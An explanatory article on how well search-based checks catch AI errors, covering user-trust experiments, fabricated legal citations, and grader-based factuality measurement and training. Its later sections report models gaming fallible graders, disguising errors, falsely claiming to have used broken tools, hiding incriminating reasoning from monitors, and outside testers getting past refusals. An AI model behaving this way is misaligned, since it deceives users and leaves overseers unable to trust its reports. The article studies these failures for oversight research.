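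| Coloured highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |

Only links and highlighting had statistically significant effects on trust, and both effects were small. Links raised trust by about 1.5% of the range of possible scores. The helpfulness figures were invented, and averaging across them hides their effect. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

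For seven of the questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could be due to chance. The other links stayed in place, so the result shows only that readers did not react to one bad link. More readers might have lost trust if all the sources had been invented. Participants spent about six seconds longer on answers with links, but the extra time did not seem to help them notice the bad ones.

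The other two answers already contained errors when Google produced them. The one on inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer too, but not in the faulty answer on vaccines.

### Colours can help when they mark the right claims

Li and Aral highlighted statements by hand in green and orange, using Google's definitions for Bard's double-check feature. Green marked statements with valid sources, and orange marked claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. They also removed the links, so participants could not click through to the evidence behind a colour.

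Each participant in this group saw some answers with both colours and others with only the orange marks. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, Li and Aral's figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that the two colours together had almost no effect, although Li and Aral write that both versions reduced trust.

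Lower trust may be the right response to an answer that contains a disputed claim. But participants rated the whole answer, so the results don't show whether they doubted only the orange claim or the sound parts too. They also spent about five seconds less on highlighted answers than on plain ones, so the colours did not lead them to read more carefully.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured decisions instead of ratings. In the first of two experiments, 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some people used an ordinary search engine and others used GPT-3.5, which gave no sources.

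On the first four choices, people with GPT-3.5 did as well as those with the search engine (95% and 92% correct) in about half the time. On the fifth, GPT-3.5 often got a Toyota's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. Accuracy on that choice was 93% with the search engine and 47% with GPT-3.5. Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car without asking again. At the end, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

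In the second experiment, 120 people made three such choices with the older GPT-3. One group saw no highlighting. Another saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less when generating them, and a third group also saw the remaining figures in green. On the third choice, where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy choices stayed high in all three groups.

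This comes closest to better-placed trust, because people rejected more false answers without making worse use of true ones. Their follow-up questions show the same pattern. Among people with highlighting who first asked for a full comparison of the cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful second question on an easy choice, when the model was usually right, compared with 15 of 31 on the hard choice.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard choice. Red therefore usually marked a wrong figure, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right one. Most real checkers are less accurate, and a model that does not know a fact may repeat its error. Even with such good labels, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

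### Buttons depend on who clicks them

Every reader of an answer sees its colours, but only those who click a verification button see the check behind it. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 477 people. Participants thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

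The assistant's style was either more or less conversational, and each participant saw one of four designs:

- no way to verify the answer;
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- a button that participants could click to check the answer;
- a button that they had to click before they could continue.

Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The icon alone did not reduce trust. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked. People also found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

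All the information in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so it couldn't show whether true answers kept their credibility. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true from false.

The drop in trust among people who clicked the optional button is also hard to interpret, since sceptical people may have been more likely to click. The required button avoids this problem because everybody had to use it. But people would soon tire of a required check on every answer, and might click through it without reading the result.

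Nearly half of participants used the button, but the share would probably be lower in everyday use, because participants saw only one answer and knew they were testing a new product. In the citation experiment, 42% of people looked at a citation at least once, but over ten questions they looked at citations for only about one answer in ten. Even if nearly half of readers used a button and it corrected all of them, more than half of readers would still have the false answer.

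In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One question was which country has the most forest per person. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Some participants always checked and others never did, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots rather than on the particular answer. Either habit wastes effort on true answers or misses false ones. Although everyone could search the web, participants still accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. A warm conversational style also made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

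Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Participants chose their own sources, so this is only a correlation. The researchers planted the chatbot's errors, so there was no particular reason to expect another AI system to share them. Consulting another system might help less with errors that models make on their own, because different models often make the same ones.

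Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. A "check this" button that only opens a page of search results may therefore make some readers more likely to believe a false answer.

### When the check itself is wrong

In 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed more than 2,000 Americans political headlines, some with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks, unlike those written by people, did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

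Despite its high detection rate, ChatGPT called some true headlines false, and people then believed them less. People also became more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them. Some readers may likewise take another checker's verdict of "not enough evidence" as mild support for a claim. Participants who chose to see the fact-checks were also more likely to believe false headlines, but not true ones.

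A wrong written explanation can mislead people just as a wrong label can. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people checked claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the ChatGPT group was faster. But when ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, they made people less accurate.

Two other recent studies show that people readily accept wrong advice. In one, Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They deliberately used a model that usually got these questions wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the results.

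| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 9% | 16% |

Average confidence rose from 30% to 76% when people had access to the AI. Some people who would have been right on their own ended up wrong after asking it. Answers of "I don't know" nearly disappeared, which is especially worrying for oversight because that is often the right answer when a checker has found little evidence.

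The Next Web also describes research from the Wharton business school, where researchers coined the term "cognitive surrender" for this kind of deference. Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and felt more confident than people working without AI. That figure measures over-reliance, but we would also need the share of correct answers they accepted to know how well they told good answers from bad. Capraro's experiment has a similar limit. Its model was nearly always wrong, so the results cannot show what people gain from good advice.

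### How flags affect the text around them

A warning on one claim can also change what readers think of the claims beside it. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in 2020. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines slightly reduced belief in those headlines. But people who saw these warnings also found the headlines without warnings more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. Readers apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that a headline had passed a check.

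A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same effect on which headlines people would consider sharing. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because this made it clearer that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

Readers can reasonably trust unflagged text somewhat more if the checker has examined all of it. When the hypothetical checker with a 70% detection rate examined a whole text, only 3.6% of the claims it passed were false. But suppose a text has 200 claims, 20 of them false, and the same checker examines only half of the text, which contains 10 of the false claims. It flags 7 false claims and 9 true ones. The 184 unflagged claims include 3 errors it missed and 10 it never examined, so 7.1% are false. A reader who assumes the checker examined everything will expect only about half as many errors as there are.

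Bard's double-check marked some statements green, which may have weakened the implied truth effect for its unmarked text. But wrong green marks, like those on the false statements about cancer drugs, are a more direct risk because they give readers an explicit reason to believe an error.

### Invented quotations that survived an AI check

Legal citations can mislead professionals too. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court's order relied on two decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both and appears to have drafted the order. An appeals court set the order aside in June 2025. The ruling appears in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025).

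In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in the opening brief were fabricated. Mixon, the managing attorney of the appeal court that decided the case, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors. Another article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, gives a slightly different account, in which Mostafavi used all four tools to draft his briefs.

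The fabrications in Mostafavi's brief were harder to spot than the invented Varghese decision in the Avianca case, because most of the decisions he cited exist but do not contain the words he quoted. The brief attributed one quotation, about repeated requests for judgment without a trial, to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real decision that never mentions the subject. A checker that confirmed only that the decision existed would have passed the citation. To catch the error, it would have had to search the decision for the quoted words, because from memory it could judge only whether they sounded plausible.

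One case can't show how often AI tools miss fabricated quotations, because courts have nothing to punish when the tools correct a brief. But in this case, the opposing lawyers also missed the errors, and appear to have learned of them only when the court raised them.

Mostafavi had not read the decisions. He said he had not known that AI could invent legal authorities, and the court accepted that he had not meant to deceive it. In September 2025 the court still ordered him to pay $10,000, and it published the opinion as a warning to other lawyers. The court wrote that, whatever tools lawyers use, they must not file any citation that the lawyer responsible "has not personally read and verified".

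## What happens when search-based checks are used to grade and train models

When a lawyer trusts a wrong verdict from a search-based check, the mistake affects one brief. AI companies run similar checks on large samples of answers to measure how often a model is wrong, and researchers use them to decide which answers to reward in training. If the checker misses some kind of error, the measured error rate excludes it and training does little to remove it.

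### The grader behind GPT-5's error rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a grader of this kind, a language model with web access that looks for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results. GPT-5 thinking and o3 are reasoning models, while GPT-5 main and GPT-4o answer more quickly.

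| | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer errors than their predecessors, but they also gave fewer correct claims. By a rough calculation from these figures, GPT-5 thinking made about 0.3 wrong claims per answer, compared with 1.1 for o3, and gave 0.5 fewer correct ones. GPT-5 main made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o and gave 0.9 fewer correct ones. The missing claims may have been padding, in which case readers lost nothing. But a model can also lower its error rate by leaving out its lowest-confidence claims, including some the reader needed.

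To validate the grader, OpenAI asked people to judge the claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

The 75% agreement is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not report how many of the sampled claims were false. Two judges who each flagged a random 10% of claims would agree on 82% of them, both passing 81% and both flagging 1%. So 75% would be a poor result if the sample had as few errors as ordinary ChatGPT answers, but a fairly good one if half the claims were false.

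As with Google DeepMind's audit of SAFE, inspecting the disagreements can't reveal errors that the grader and the people both missed. To estimate how many there were, OpenAI would have to give specialists a random sample of the claims on which they agreed, and enough time to investigate them.

The people also did not see anything that the grader had failed to extract. If it had dropped the word "steel" from the sentence about the imaginary Strathan Bridge, nobody could have noticed the mistake. The 75% therefore describes how well the grader judges the claims it extracts, and the share of errors it finds in a whole answer could be much lower.

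### How o3 graded its own answers

For long answers to public test questions, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. The questions came from FActScore, which asks for biographies, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. The procedure had two steps:

1. o3 listed the factual claims in the answer that were relevant to the question, replacing pronouns with names. The instructions warned that there might be as many as 100.
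2. Fresh copies of o3 each received ten claims, along with the question and the full answer. They could run up to three searches per claim, then marked it true, false or unsure and recorded the evidence.

The copies saw the full answer so that they could allow for mistakes in the list of claims. If a claim was false but the answer was not, the claim did not count as an error. This rule does not cover the opposite case, where the answer is false but the claim is true. In the Quillan example, the checker turned a false statement into a true claim by attributing the medal to the wrong bridge, and o3's instructions would not have caught the original error.

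For models that had answered without web access, o3 was also instructed not to count false statements about what information exists online. Such a model could therefore wrongly tell a user that no reliable information on a subject was available, and its score would not change. OpenAI also does not explain how "unsure" verdicts affected the error rate.

GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. But o3 graded both its own answers and GPT-5's. If o3 is more likely to miss its own mistakes, GPT-5's real lead would be larger than the measured one.

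Errors that both models make and the grader misses would instead exaggerate GPT-5's lead. Suppose o3 makes 10 errors and GPT-5 makes 4, with 3 missed errors in common. The grader then counts 7 errors for o3 and 1 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 appears to make one-seventh as many errors when it really makes two-fifths as many. OpenAI's results do not show which effect was larger.

### Newer results

For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a grader with web access checked answers to three sets of difficult prompts. One set resembled ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, one came from conversations in which users had reported an error, and one covered medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on each set. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by roughly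 30% on the other two sets. With these results, OpenAI published no new figure for agreement between the grader and people.

The same update also made the model's answers shorter. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that answers with at least one error became 68% less common on medical, legal and financial prompts, and that answers in general became more direct, with less extra detail. Shorter answers give the model fewer chances to make an error. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the average length fell by about a fifth, from 1,922 characters for GPT-5.5 Instant to 1,514 for Sol.

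Length can explain only a small part of the improvement, however. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 40% of ten-claim answers will contain an error, compared with 34% of eight-claim answers, a relative drop of 16% rather than 68%. OpenAI already adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn marks. It describes no adjustment for the share of answers with an error, a measure that favours short answers.

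OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only conversations in which users had reported an error. OpenAI measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

Adding a test for the reported error is useful because a person has already found the mistake and the grader only has to recognise it. But users report only the errors they notice, so a plausible wrong date that nobody questioned would never enter the test.

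Anthropic also tests its models for hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists reducing hallucination among the model's core training objectives and reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Companies choose their own prompts and graders, so such results are better for comparing models from the same company than models from different companies.

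### Rewarding answers that pass the check

A grader's score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, OpenAI scored answers for it and used the scores as a reward when training GPT-5.

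A reward for factual precision alone would favour very short answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore rewards detail and relevance as well as precision. VeriScore measures precision, and scoring the other two involves another language model as a judge. On six tests of long answers, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points, and its answers became over 20% more detailed.

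*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward. The system retrieves documents related to the answer and gives 1 if they support everything in it, and 0 otherwise. An answer with nine true claims and one false one would score 90% for precision but get a reward of 0, so the model can't raise its reward by surrounding an error with true statements.

This reward gives no credit for detail either, so the method also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is meant to preserve correct answers the model could already give. For short questions, the aim is for the model to answer when it can and admit when it does not know.

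False alarms could still push such a model towards short answers, even when everything it writes is true. Suppose an all-or-nothing reward relied on the hypothetical checker from the first section, which wrongly flags 10% of true claims. If its mistakes were independent, an entirely true answer with five claims would get the reward 59% of the time, and one with ten claims only 35% of the time.

Training can also reward vagueness. "The museum opened in the 1980s" is less likely to be wrong than "The museum opened in 1986", but a checker that scores only whether claims are supported gives both full marks. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses this by listing the information that a good answer to each question should cover and basing the reward on how much of it the answer includes. If the list included the exact year, the vaguer sentence would get no credit.

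Developers sometimes want a model to say less. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 thinking mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5 thinking mini made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none. A user who can look up the answer elsewhere is much better off with GPT-5 thinking mini.

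*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the check to the model's reasoning. A language model judges each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence, and the reward combines these verdicts with whether the final answer is right. A right answer reached through a false statement therefore gets a lower reward than one reached through reasoning that the evidence supports. The sentence-by-sentence verdicts also give the model more to learn from than a single grade at the end.

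Searching during training is expensive. SAFE cost $0.49 per answer in one test, and at that rate, checking eight answers to each of 10,000 questions would cost about $39,000. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by preparing a checklist of facts in advance and training a separate model to score truthfulness, neither of which requires a search while the main model is learning. The researchers use retrieval again to test the finished model, so the test does not simply repeat the reward. But a truthfulness model with no access to outside evidence may reward false claims that it has learned to score as true.

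### Errors that training leaves behind

Even a reward that works as intended can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in a set of answers. Five are of a kind the checker catches 90% of the time, such as wrong dates, and five are of a kind it catches 10% of the time, such as missing conditions. Suppose also that training removes each kind in proportion to how often the checker catches it.

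| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that are easy to catch | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Errors that are hard to catch | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All errors | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Errors the checker reports | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The developer measures an 82% drop in errors, from 5.0 to 0.9, but the actual drop is 50%.

The checker's detection rate has also fallen from 50% to 18%, although the checker has not changed, because training has removed most of the errors it was good at finding. A developer who validated the checker before training and assumed it still caught half the errors would estimate that 1.8 errors remained instead of 5.

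To avoid this mistake, the developer would have to validate the checker again on the trained model's answers. People would need to examine whole answers, including claims the checker had passed or never extracted. A different checker for the final test would also help, but only if it caught errors the training checker missed.

The outcome is worse if the model learns to disguise errors instead of removing them. Suppose 2 of the 4.5 easy errors that disappeared return as hard ones, perhaps because the model now implies the same false claim without stating it. The answers then contain 7 errors, and the checker reports 1.1. Measured errors have fallen by 78% and real errors by 30%.

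This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward. OpenAI warns that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty. It now also tracks cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, and calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure.

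### What a search cannot test

A web search can test a claim only if somebody has published evidence about it. Much of what people need to know about an AI system is not on the web, including whether it did what it reports. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, writes, "I looked this up, and the Strathan Bridge opened in 1958." A checker can confirm the year, but no web page will show whether the agent looked anything up.

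OpenAI tested this kind of honesty in GPT-5 thinking and o3. In one test, the models had to answer questions using tools, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. In other tests, they received programming tasks with an obstacle, such as missing network access, or questions about an image that OpenAI had removed. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

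| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Programming task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 thinking on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The improvement therefore shows that this training worked in familiar situations, but is weaker evidence that it would work in unfamiliar ones.

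If a model's search fails while it is checking its own answer, it can invent a result and mark a claim as supported without having checked anything. Another search might confirm the claim, but it would not show that the original check never happened. The developer therefore has to record the searches outside the model and withhold the verdict if none succeeded.

In a newer and simpler test, OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a search but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In programming tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, Sol also misreported its work four times as often as Astra, which could include falsely claiming to have verified something. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its own products.

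*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions would be hard to catch with a factual check, because every statement in the report could be true.

A search also cannot show why a model acted as it did. Developers look for that in the model's written reasoning, but this evidence is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote there than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. However, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in these tests.

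When a model writes up new research, a search can find earlier work and check citations, but it cannot confirm a result that nobody else has produced. To discover that the write-up overstates what the experiments found, a reviewer has to examine the experiments or rerun them.

### The people who check the checkers

What people already believe about a system affects how they judge it, which can make human review a less reliable safeguard. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually, but not always, right. Such people may trust the model too readily (automation bias) and may also favour evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias).

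In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions and could discuss them with GPT-4, which got 75% right by itself. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This gave them no overall advantage but improved their accuracy on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

A second experiment was closer to a search-based check. Participants read long answers by GPT-4 and researched the claims online, and GPT-4 also guided one group's research. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong.

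Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They found that some of the benefit probably came from people knowing things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so success at overseeing an old model is weak evidence that people can oversee a new one.

The same biases could affect the validation of a grader, because people who expect it to be right may side with it when they review disagreements. OpenAI does not report whether the people who inspected the disagreements over GPT-5 knew which verdicts were the grader's. Hiding this information from them would be an easy precaution.

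Outside reviewers would have less interest in a flattering result, but they need to see more than the public does. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unpublished information such as the design of its monitoring system and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. The institute, which was testing protections against misuse rather than factual accuracy, found several ways around the model's refusals, including one that got past every safeguard. Similar access could let outsiders compare a model's reports with records of what it did, which no web search can provide.
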